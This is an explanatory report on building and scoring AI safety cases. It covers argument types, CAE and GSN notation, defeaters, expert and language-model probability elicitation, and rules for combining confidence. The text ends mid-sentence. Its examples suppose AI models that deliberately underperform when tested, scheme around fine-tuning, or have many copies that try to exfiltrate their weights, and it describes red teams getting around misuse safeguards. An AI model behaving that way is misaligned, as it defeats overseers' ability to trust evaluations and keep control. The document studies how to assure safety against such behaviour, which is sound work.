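# Aggregating evidence and assigning confidence to a complete AI safety case

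## What an AI safety case contains and what the 2024 framework left open

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting for a stated time. Normally the organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or another evaluator decides whether to accept it. The practice comes from industries in which a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965; carmaking, healthcare and other industries took it up later. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the demand for an explicit argument of how the design and the tests together make the system safe dates from the 1970s. Engineers began to organise that argument around claims in the 1990s.

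Much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses a narrower definition than usual, in which the developer has to argue that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a fixed deployment window is below an acceptable threshold. It gives 0.1% as an example of a threshold, and billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe.

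### Six steps and four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues modelled their six-step procedure on older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail.

1. Define the system and the decision. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy (AI models, other software, the people who review outputs) and where, for instance to 1,000 test users through a chat window. Clymer and colleagues call the whole collection the macrosystem.
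2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague to check, so the developer replaces it with concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting. These concern people and infrastructure and not the AI's behaviour. One example is that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from the AI, which auditors could check by trying to break in.
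4. Split the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of a model together with the classifiers that watch its output.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Assess the risk from interactions between subsystems. Many copies of a model might try to smuggle out their weights at the same moment, or a malicious prompt might spread from copy to copy.

Feakins and colleagues object that all this starts too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing tests at the end is only one part of the case. This is a fair criticism of the framework's emphasis, although Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September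 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

For the risk assessments in steps five and six, the developer can choose among four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without any restrictions. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the restrictions in place, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause the harm but claims that it would not. In a deference argument, AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues compare these to four reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond: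 the robber is an infant, the robber is in jail, the robber does not steal, or the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure. They expected developers to move through the four kinds in this order as AI became more powerful.

They then rated sixteen specific arguments on three scales, each with three levels.

| Level | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Needs breakthroughs of a kind the field has not yet seen | Only supplements stronger arguments | Falls short of the moderate level |
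| Moderate | Needs research advances, but of a kind that already arrive bit by bit | Can bring risk below the acceptable level only together with other arguments of similar strength | Works for AI that automates at least half of cognitive tasks, by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies |
| Strong | Needs no fundamental advance; a frontier company could finish the work within a year | Can bring catastrophic risk below the acceptable level alone | Works for AI whose collective output humans can no longer reliably evaluate |

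No argument got the top mark on all three.

Dangerous capability evaluations, the main way to support an inability argument, show how the ratings work. Testers list the strategies by which someone could cause an unacceptable outcome with the AI, then design safe proxy tasks that the AI should manage if it could carry out those strategies. They also fine-tune the model (train it further) on demonstrations to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the strategies. Clymer and colleagues rated the method's practicality moderate to strong, because developers can run such tests now but nobody understands well when fine-tuning reveals everything a model can do. They rated its maximum strength as strong, provided there is a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Its scalability is weak, since an AI that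 could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

### Inability claims in 2026

The ratings are judgements from March 2024. Evaluations at the time strongly suggested that no AI system could develop a biological weapon by itself or sustain itself on the internet, so inability was the obvious argument to start with. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also relies on inability, listing capability "red lines" that the system does not cross.

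Developers can no longer say this for some harms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore cannot make a cyber inability argument for Astra.

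The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more mixed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report from the same day, Anthropic concedes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company still judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement about an earlier model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than before. The inability claim therefore no longer holds for known weapons, and for novel weapons it holds by a smaller margin than the "strong" rating assumed.

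The arguments that replace inability are mostly about control. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos for vetted organisations and Fable for everyone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to all users. Developers also combine different kinds of argument in a single case. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an argument from inability. It then claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely (trustworthiness) and that safeguards are likely to mitigate some of the remaining harm (control). A reader of such a case has to judge several partial arguments together, and rating each argument alone does not help much with that.

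### One argument in two notations

Developers usually draw a safety case as a tree, and the two common formats are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For example, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute wrote a CAE template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk (*Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024).

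In this notation, a claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. The template's top-level claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two lower-level claims, called subclaims, support it. The first is that the system would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The argument also needs a side-claim, which is a claim that the step from the subclaims to the top-level claim is justified. Here the side-claim is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition.

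For the first subclaim, the template follows the usual pattern of capability evaluations. The developer picks a scenario, such as a person without hacking skills using the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The lowest level of the argument is a leaf claim, which rests directly on evidence, for example that the AI scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument also depends on several side-claims, including that the exercises predict success in real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

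The second subclaim is harder to support, because nobody can test for an unknown kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues support it with evidence that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the AI offline quickly if the case fails. Feakins and colleagues object that this evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument connecting the two. A fast response limits the damage from a new attack but does not show that the AI cannot invent one, so half of this "inability" case is an argument from control.

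Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in the missing steps with details that they describe as hypothetical. They added a seven-day time limit, which the original template lacks, and paired it with the claim that because no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of detection, a novel attack that uses AI will not do so either.

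In CAE, the seven-day fragment starts with a box for the claim that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI offline takes at most seven days. Below it, a node for the argument step, of the type called decomposition, leads to three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case in the light of the attack. (For the total to stay within seven days, this can take five at most.)
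- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The node also has a side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay. The conclusion depends on it, because a week spent waiting for a meeting between two stages would break the limit even if each stage ran on time. Evidence goes at the bottom of the argument. For the third subclaim, it is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with its own side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to this last step. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. Here, it is evidence that the company would not follow its protocol under pressure.

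In GSN, the same fragment has the same overall shape but uses more kinds of symbol. The seven-day claim becomes a goal, drawn as a rectangle. The strategy, something like "argue over each stage of the response", goes below it in a parallelogram, and three further goals go below the strategy. The test of the protocol becomes a solution, which in GSN is a reference to data or results. GSN has no special symbol for a side-claim, so the author could write "no delay between stages" as an assumption attached to the strategy, or as a fourth goal if it needs its own evidence. The definition of a new type of attack could go in a separate context symbol.

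GSN shows more of the background explicitly and has a long record. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this format. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers can read it more easily. As Bloomfield and Rushby use it, CAE also makes side-claims hard to overlook. Neither notation includes defeaters in its basic set of symbols, and CAE uses them as an addition.

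Neither notation shows whether the argument is good. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a link between subclaims and the claim above them can mean that the subclaims guarantee that claim or only suggest it, and the author has to say which. The diagram of the seven-day fragment would also look the same whether monitoring caught nearly all new attacks or half of them.

### What the framework left open

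Clymer and colleagues recommend GSN for laying out a complete case. Developers can "optionally" assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of each claim depends on others. Clymer and colleagues give two short formulas for doing this but say much less about where the probabilities should come from. They come closest to a method in their treatment of control, where testers let the AI attempt a catastrophe in a mock environment and count how often it succeeds and how often it gets caught. The framework has nothing comparable for claims such as that the testers thought of every important strategy. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as simply true or false and leave degrees of confidence to future research.

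The framework covers dependence between arguments even less. An argument of moderate strength can reduce risk enough only in combination with others, but the framework has no test for whether two moderate arguments add anything to each other. Suppose a developer relies on a capability evaluation and on tests of its monitoring system. If the model deliberately underperforms whenever it detects a test, both results look reassuring for the same bad reason, and the second adds little to the first. Clymer and colleagues discuss AI systems that fail together, such as a model and its watchdog that make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, but they hardly address the separate problem of arguments that fail together.

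The same gap appears at the level of the complete case, which has to cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control at once. Goemans and colleagues address it with a single side-claim that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. They expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to support this claim.

There is also no standard for the final judgement. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators write guidelines for assessing safety cases and set lower thresholds for worse outcomes, but they do not write the guidelines, and their 0.1% figure is only an illustration. Two and a half years later, OpenAI still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices.

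## Testing the argument and putting a probability on each claim

Assurance 2.0 is one of the most developed methods for finding the missing probabilities. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three layers of work. Assessors check the logic of the argument, then search for defeaters, and only then put numbers on the uncertainty that remains. Assessors may still have to return to the logic after that, for instance if an assumption they treated as certain turns out to need a probability.

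### Logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, separate validity from soundness. An argument is valid if each step's conclusion is exactly the claim that the next step up uses. A valid argument is also sound if assessors accept the justification for every step and find the evidence for every leaf claim strong enough to proceed as if the claim were true. They prefer steps whose premises guarantee the conclusion, because a step whose premises only support it leaves a doubt unstated, so nobody can investigate it.

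A probability attached to an unsound argument means little, because it measures confidence in premises from which the conclusion does not follow. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. The counts seemed to support putting armour on the fuselage, but most planes with heavy engine damage had not returned to be counted. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes. Greater certainty about the counts would not have made the argument for armouring the fuselage sound.

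Bloomfield and Rushby call this the difference between "something measured" and "something useful". In the cyber case, the measured claim is that the model failed a set of hacking exercises, and the useful claim is that it could not help a real attacker. A developer can be sure of the first claim and still have little reason to believe the second.

### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

People who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed, so someone else needs to challenge it. Barrett and colleagues compare the two sides to defence and prosecution lawyers. They propose that the team first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case then do the same, followed by outside critics. A critic might find a log in which the AI completes a real attack, which directly contradicts a claim that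 it cannot. Other objections, known as defeaters, undermine the evidence (the testers lost half the results) or its link to the claim (the exercises do not resemble real attacks).

From the moment somebody raises a defeater until the team has dealt with it, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that any probabilities already attached to those claims become meaningless. If the defeater turns out to be mistaken, the claims count as supported again. If reviewers uphold it, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

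An unsupported claim may still be true. Suppose reviewers uphold the defeater that the company would not follow its shutdown protocol under pressure. The claim that the AI goes offline within a day becomes unsupported, and so do the seven-day limit and the top-level claim. Deployment might still be safe, perhaps because the model cannot invent new attacks at all. Bloomfield and Rushby mark a claim as false if reviewers establish its exact negation. Even then, the claims above it are only unsupported, because a bad argument for a conclusion does not refute it.

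The number of defeaters a team has resolved is a poor measure of diligence, because the team can raise it by adding trivial variations. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that teams record the reasoning, assumptions and potential severity for each defeater. This matters most for the defeaters a team dismisses, because reviewers otherwise cannot check its reasons for dismissing them.

Some doubts remain after this work. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk (likelihood multiplied by severity). A doubt is significant if its risk exceeds the threshold of concern on its own, and the developer must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. For example, ten could be acceptable when a hundred would not be. A category of minor doubts is manageable if the developer keeps their number and combined severity below the threshold. Doubts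 are negligible if even a large number of the same kind stay below the threshold together, as with warnings about coding style. Only manageable and negligible doubts are allowed in a finished case.

This sorting is hard to apply to frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the risk assessment to "best-efforts expert review", and Barrett and colleagues had trouble classifying the doubt that monitoring might miss a new type of attack. To classify it, an expert has to estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

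### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Once the argument has passed these checks, assessors can ask how strongly the evidence supports each leaf claim. The obvious figure is P(C|E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E. But this can be high simply because assessors believed the claim from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also measure the weight of the evidence, and they discuss several formulas for it. Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares belief after and before the evidence:

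log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Good's measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

If the evidence is equally likely either way, Good's measure is zero, and the evidence cannot separate the claim from its negation.

As an invented example, suppose assessors give a probability of 0.70 to the claim C that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They then plan a test that a model without the capability fails with probability 0.95. The test is bad at drawing out ability, so a model with the capability also fails it with probability 0.40. The probability that the model lacks the capability and fails is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability that it has the capability and fails is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. If the model fails (E), the posterior P(C|E) is 0.665 / (0.665 +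 0.12), or about 0.85. With a better test, which a model with the capability fails with probability only 0.10, the posterior is about 0.96.

| How often a capable model fails the test | P(C\|E) | Good's measure (base 10) | Keynes's measure (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The test result is the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from how well the testers drew out the model's ability. The final probability also depends on the prior. An assessor who started at 0.95 would reach 0.98 with the bad test, which looks better than the 0.96 a more sceptical colleague would reach with the good test. Good's measure for the bad test would still be 0.38, because it does not depend on the prior.

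More testing helps only if it could give a different result. If the developer repeats the bad test and every model that failed once fails again, the posterior stays at 0.85. A second test that is just as weak, but whose errors have unrelated causes, would raise it to about 0.93. More generally, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the most valuable extra evidence is whatever would be surprising if the claim were false, given what assessors already have.

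They do not say how much weight is enough, and they allow assessors to apply these ideas without exact numbers. Once assessors accept the weight of the evidence, they use the posterior probability as their confidence in the claim, subject to any doubt about its side-claims.

### Which probabilities can be measured

The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities come from different sources. Some claims follow directly from test results. Barrett and colleagues would give a probability of 1 to the claim that a model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Other probabilities can be estimated from frequencies. A developer could estimate the 40% in the example by testing models it knows have the capability, and could count how often a monitor catches staged attacks. Even these estimates require judgement, because someone has to decide whether the staged attacks resemble real ones.

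The claim that the company would take its AI offline within a day of the safety case failing rests almost entirely on judgement. A successful drill shows that engineers can shut the AI down in that time, but it is hardly evidence about whether executives would give the order with a popular product and a great deal of revenue at stake.

The probability that executives would withdraw the product if the safety case failed is harder to check than an ordinary forecast. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) distinguish forecasts, which people can eventually score against events, from rates that depend on stated assumptions. If the safety case never fails, nobody will find out what the executives would have done. If it does fail and they withdraw the product, that single outcome fits a probability of 60% about as well as one of 95%.

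### Asking experts and language models

The usual way to get these probabilities is to ask a panel of experts. In a Delphi study, a method that the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give probabilities and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers, and then revise their own. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant in which the experts discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates need experts who know both the area of harm and AI development, and that very few people know both.

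Expertise does not guarantee more accurate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared domain experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they built a panel from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as technology futurist or macroeconomist. Each instance gave a probability, received a summary of the round and then answered again. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers stayed stable.

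Barrett and colleagues tried the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all dating from after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often things happened. Barrett and colleagues say the comparison gave the crowd an advantage, because its final forecasts could draw on six months or more of extra news. They call the result preliminary, limit it to the questions they selected, and expect human experts to remain on such panels for now.

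Another reason for caution is that the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the crowd. A forecaster who always gives cautious answers can be well calibrated but not much help in telling likely events from unlikely ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* also warns that tests on resolved questions are error-prone and often leak information about the answers, although choosing recent questions reduces the risk of leaks.

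Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters of the cyber case were to hold.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the system down | 67% |
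| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers cannot see all the ways users enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, which is useful to an outside reviewer, but not that it is accurate. Seven of the estimates are so close together that they hardly help a developer decide which problem to tackle first. The wording is also a problem, because it is unclear what would make "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" false, and having an incentive not to shut a system down is different from refusing to do it. The 19% estimate for scheming comes from a model with an October 2023 knowledge cutoff, so it should carry almost no weight in a case about a 2026 system.

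Language models have since become much better forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute has to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024, however, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described Metaculus results from May 2026 in which AI was close to the crowd but still far behind professional forecasters. Even on the less favorable results, the best systems now forecast public events respectably.

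Evidence about quantities that nobody can observe directly is more relevant to safety cases. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of simulated experts to estimate an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity benchmarks from the results of other agents. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five or six percentage points on average. Their estimates of their own uncertainty were much worse. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A safety case that used the edge of such a range as its worst case would often be wrong.

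Models also tend to agree with human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the probabilities in a ransomware scenario to within 6% of human estimates on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates varied less than the humans' did, which could reflect real agreement or a lack of independent views. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a ransomware study and found a persistent gap between models and humans. They traced it to an ambiguous question, and a clearer version gave consistent answers. The wording of questions may therefore matter as much as the choice of panel.

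None of this work tested a claim much like the one about executives. Benchmark scores are very different from boardroom decisions, and agreement between models and experts is weak evidence when the experts have no track record either. A developer can do more by making the safety case depend less on that claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. Reviewers could then check who has the power to withdraw the product, which is easier than predicting how its owners would behave under pressure.

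## Combining the claims into an overall risk estimate

Once every leaf claim and side-claim has a probability, the next step is to combine them into one probability for the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the seven-day fragment of the cyber case, using made-up probabilities for seven components. Given the evidence, they assigned 0.6 to detection within a day, 0.9 to revising the safety case and 0.8 to taking the AI offline. They assigned 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to the side-claims about that evidence, and 0.8 to the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay.

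Barrett and colleagues combined the confidences in the components using two simple rules that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts the total doubt across all components from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. The product rule multiplies the confidences, which gives 0.17.

Because the inputs are invented, we can learn little about a real developer from either result. Barrett and colleagues learned more by working backwards from a target confidence. Under either rule, 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A complete case has many more components, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence that executives would withdraw a popular product.

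Only the product rule needs the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules. The chance that at least one claim fails is never greater than the sum of their individual chances of failing, however the failures are related. The sum-of-doubts rule therefore gives a safe lower bound on confidence. The probability that all the claims are true also cannot exceed that of the least likely claim, which here is detection at 0.6. Confidence in the seven-day claim therefore lies between 0 and 0.6, and knowing more about the dependencies could only narrow that range.

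### Matching the rule to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both, confidence falls with each level of the argument, so the figure at the top is always very low and has little to do with the actual argument. A developer who adds a claim to make the case more thorough gets a lower score. The underlying problem is that logic treats all subclaims alike, requiring each to be true, but authors group them under a claim for different reasons. The subclaims might be steps in a sequence, cover different situations, or give separate reasons to believe the same thing.

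Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplying the subclaims' probabilities is exactly right for the seven-day fragment, because the fragment is a sequence. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The subclaims already have this conditional form (the five days for revising the safety case start when someone detects the attack), so the calculation is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218. The lower figure of 0.17 also includes the side-claim about delays.

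This is exact only if the assessors really answered the conditional questions. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and team may serve all three stages. If so, a company that has managed the first two on time is more likely to manage the third, and the third probability should reflect that.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their rules with three subclaims that have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

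| Rule | Calculation | Confidence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All subclaims must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on one another |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All must hold, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must hold, and each builds on the ones before (0.89 and 0.95 are the conditional probabilities) |
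| Weighted partition | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Each covers a separate share of the possible situations |
| Maximum | Highest of the three | 0.90 | Each supports the same conclusion, but their doubts may overlap completely |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 | Each supports the same conclusion, and their doubts are independent |

The remaining doubt in the top-level claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, depending on the combination rule. Better evidence has a much smaller effect. Halving the doubt in all three subclaims would raise the product only from 0.61 to 0.79. A developer could therefore improve its overall figure more by relabelling a step of the argument than by months of testing, so reviewers should check the reason for each rule before they check the inputs.

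The inputs also mean different things in different rows. Multiplying the doubts is appropriate only if each subclaim would be a good reason to believe the conclusion by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a program that engineers check by testing (95% confidence) and by static analysis, an automated inspection of the code (90%). The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. Doubts about the stages of an emergency response can't be multiplied this way, because quick detection does not help if nobody turns the AI off.

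Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by confidence in the side-claim, which here is that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls to just under 90%, which is less than the confidence from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the test results still provide some evidence if the methods turn out to be related. Applying the maximum rule in that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

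The weighted partition is correct when exactly one of the listed situations will arise, for example hazard A alone, hazard B alone, or anything else. It is easy to misuse for frontier AI because people may try to use a widely used model for cyberattacks and for weapons development on the same day. Suppose a developer has 99% confidence that it has cyber risk under control, 99% for weapons and 50% for loss of control. The average is 83%, but the probability that all three are under control is at most 50%.

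### Arguments that fail together

Multiplying the doubts gives the highest figure in the table, but this rule also loses the most accuracy if the doubts are not independent. If a developer is 90% confident in safety based on a capability evaluation and 90% confident based on a test of its monitoring, and the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

Now suppose that five of the ten points of doubt in each argument have a common cause, a model that underperforms on purpose in tests. With probability 0.05, both arguments fail together. In the other 95% of cases, each fails separately with a probability of about 0.053, which keeps the total doubt in each argument at 10%. The combined doubt is

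0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

so confidence is 94.7%, and the doubt is about five times what the developer thought. More arguments with the same weakness hardly help, since even a hundred of them could not bring confidence above 95%. Evidence about the common cause would do far more. If the developer could reduce the chance of deliberate underperformance from 5% to 1%, the two original arguments would together give 98.7%.

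The two rules in the 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues allow for this kind of dependence:

P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A|not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The "and" rule is for claims that must both hold, and the "or" rule is for cases where one is enough. The important term in the "or" rule is P(A|not B), the probability that argument A holds when argument B has failed. In the example it is only about 47%, because the failure of B makes deliberate underperformance much more likely. Multiplying the two arguments' probabilities of failure assumes that it is still 90%.

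When a safety case has many dependencies, the developer can use a Bayesian network to combine the probabilities. Deliberate underperformance would get its own node, with arrows to the evaluation and the monitoring test, and software would calculate how a change in one probability affects the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks for steps with complicated dependencies. They warn that no program can derive the network from the safety case, because the diagram of an argument does not contain the dependencies and somebody who understands the system has to add them. They admit that the probabilities in their own example are "plucked from the air", and they value the exercise mostly for exploring what-if questions.

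A probability of 50% can mean either balanced evidence or no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor can put 0.6 on a claim being true and 0.1 on its being false, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility (one minus the belief that it is false) is 0.9. Subjective Logic is a related method with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to carry confidence through an entire argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies it to systems already in operation.

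Separating ignorance from disbelief would help with a claim such as the absence of novel attacks, where there is little evidence either way. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider these methods a poor fit for anything above the level of evidence. They think the methods mix up whether an argument is sound with how strong it is, and researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining the values.

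### Many copies of one model

Dependence also matters when a developer runs many copies of a model. If each of n copies has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and a hundred copies, that is 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers can react to failed attempts. Suppose the developer shuts down every copy as soon as it catches one attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If attempts continue until one or the other happens, and each is independent of the rest, the probability is

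P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

If 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches half of them, the risk is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, however many copies there are.

This lower figure holds only if the developer shuts everything down and the attempts come one at a time. If a hundred copies act at once, the developer has no time to react, and the risk is back at 63%. Copies might also learn from attempts that nobody noticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

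The copies' failures are probably not independent either, because the copies have the same weights. If there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a dangerous hidden goal, running more copies does not raise that chance, because either every copy has the goal or none does.

### Confidence and risk

Suppose a developer ends up with 95% confidence in the claim that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. This does not mean that the risk is 5%, since the claim could be wrong without a catastrophe following. It does not mean that the risk is 0.1% either. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two numbers as follows:

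R = P(ok) × R(ok) + [1 − P(ok)] × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk without the argument's support. If R(not ok) is 10%, the expected risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00595

or about 0.6%, six times the figure in the claim. More than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. Halving the claimed risk to 0.05% would therefore barely change the total, but raising confidence to 99% would cut it to 0.2%. The difficulty is R(not ok), because the developer has to estimate how dangerous its system would be if its own reasons for thinking it safe were mistaken.

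Barrett and colleagues note that developers can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. A developer could claim, with little confidence, that its system poses no cyber risk at all. Or it could include a probability in the argument itself and claim, with more confidence, that the chance of damage above a certain amount is no more than some percentage.

### Numbers inside the argument

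Some nuclear safety cases make a top-level claim about how often a system fails when someone needs it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm.

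The developer pays a red team to get around the safeguards and records how long the team takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The safeguards would delay a real attacker by a similar amount of time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model needs 100 hours to reach a certain chance of success, and the safeguards add 150 hours. The novice now needs 250 hours for the same chance, and fewer people will persist that long.

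Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D) and how much time attackers would invest. The yearly risk is

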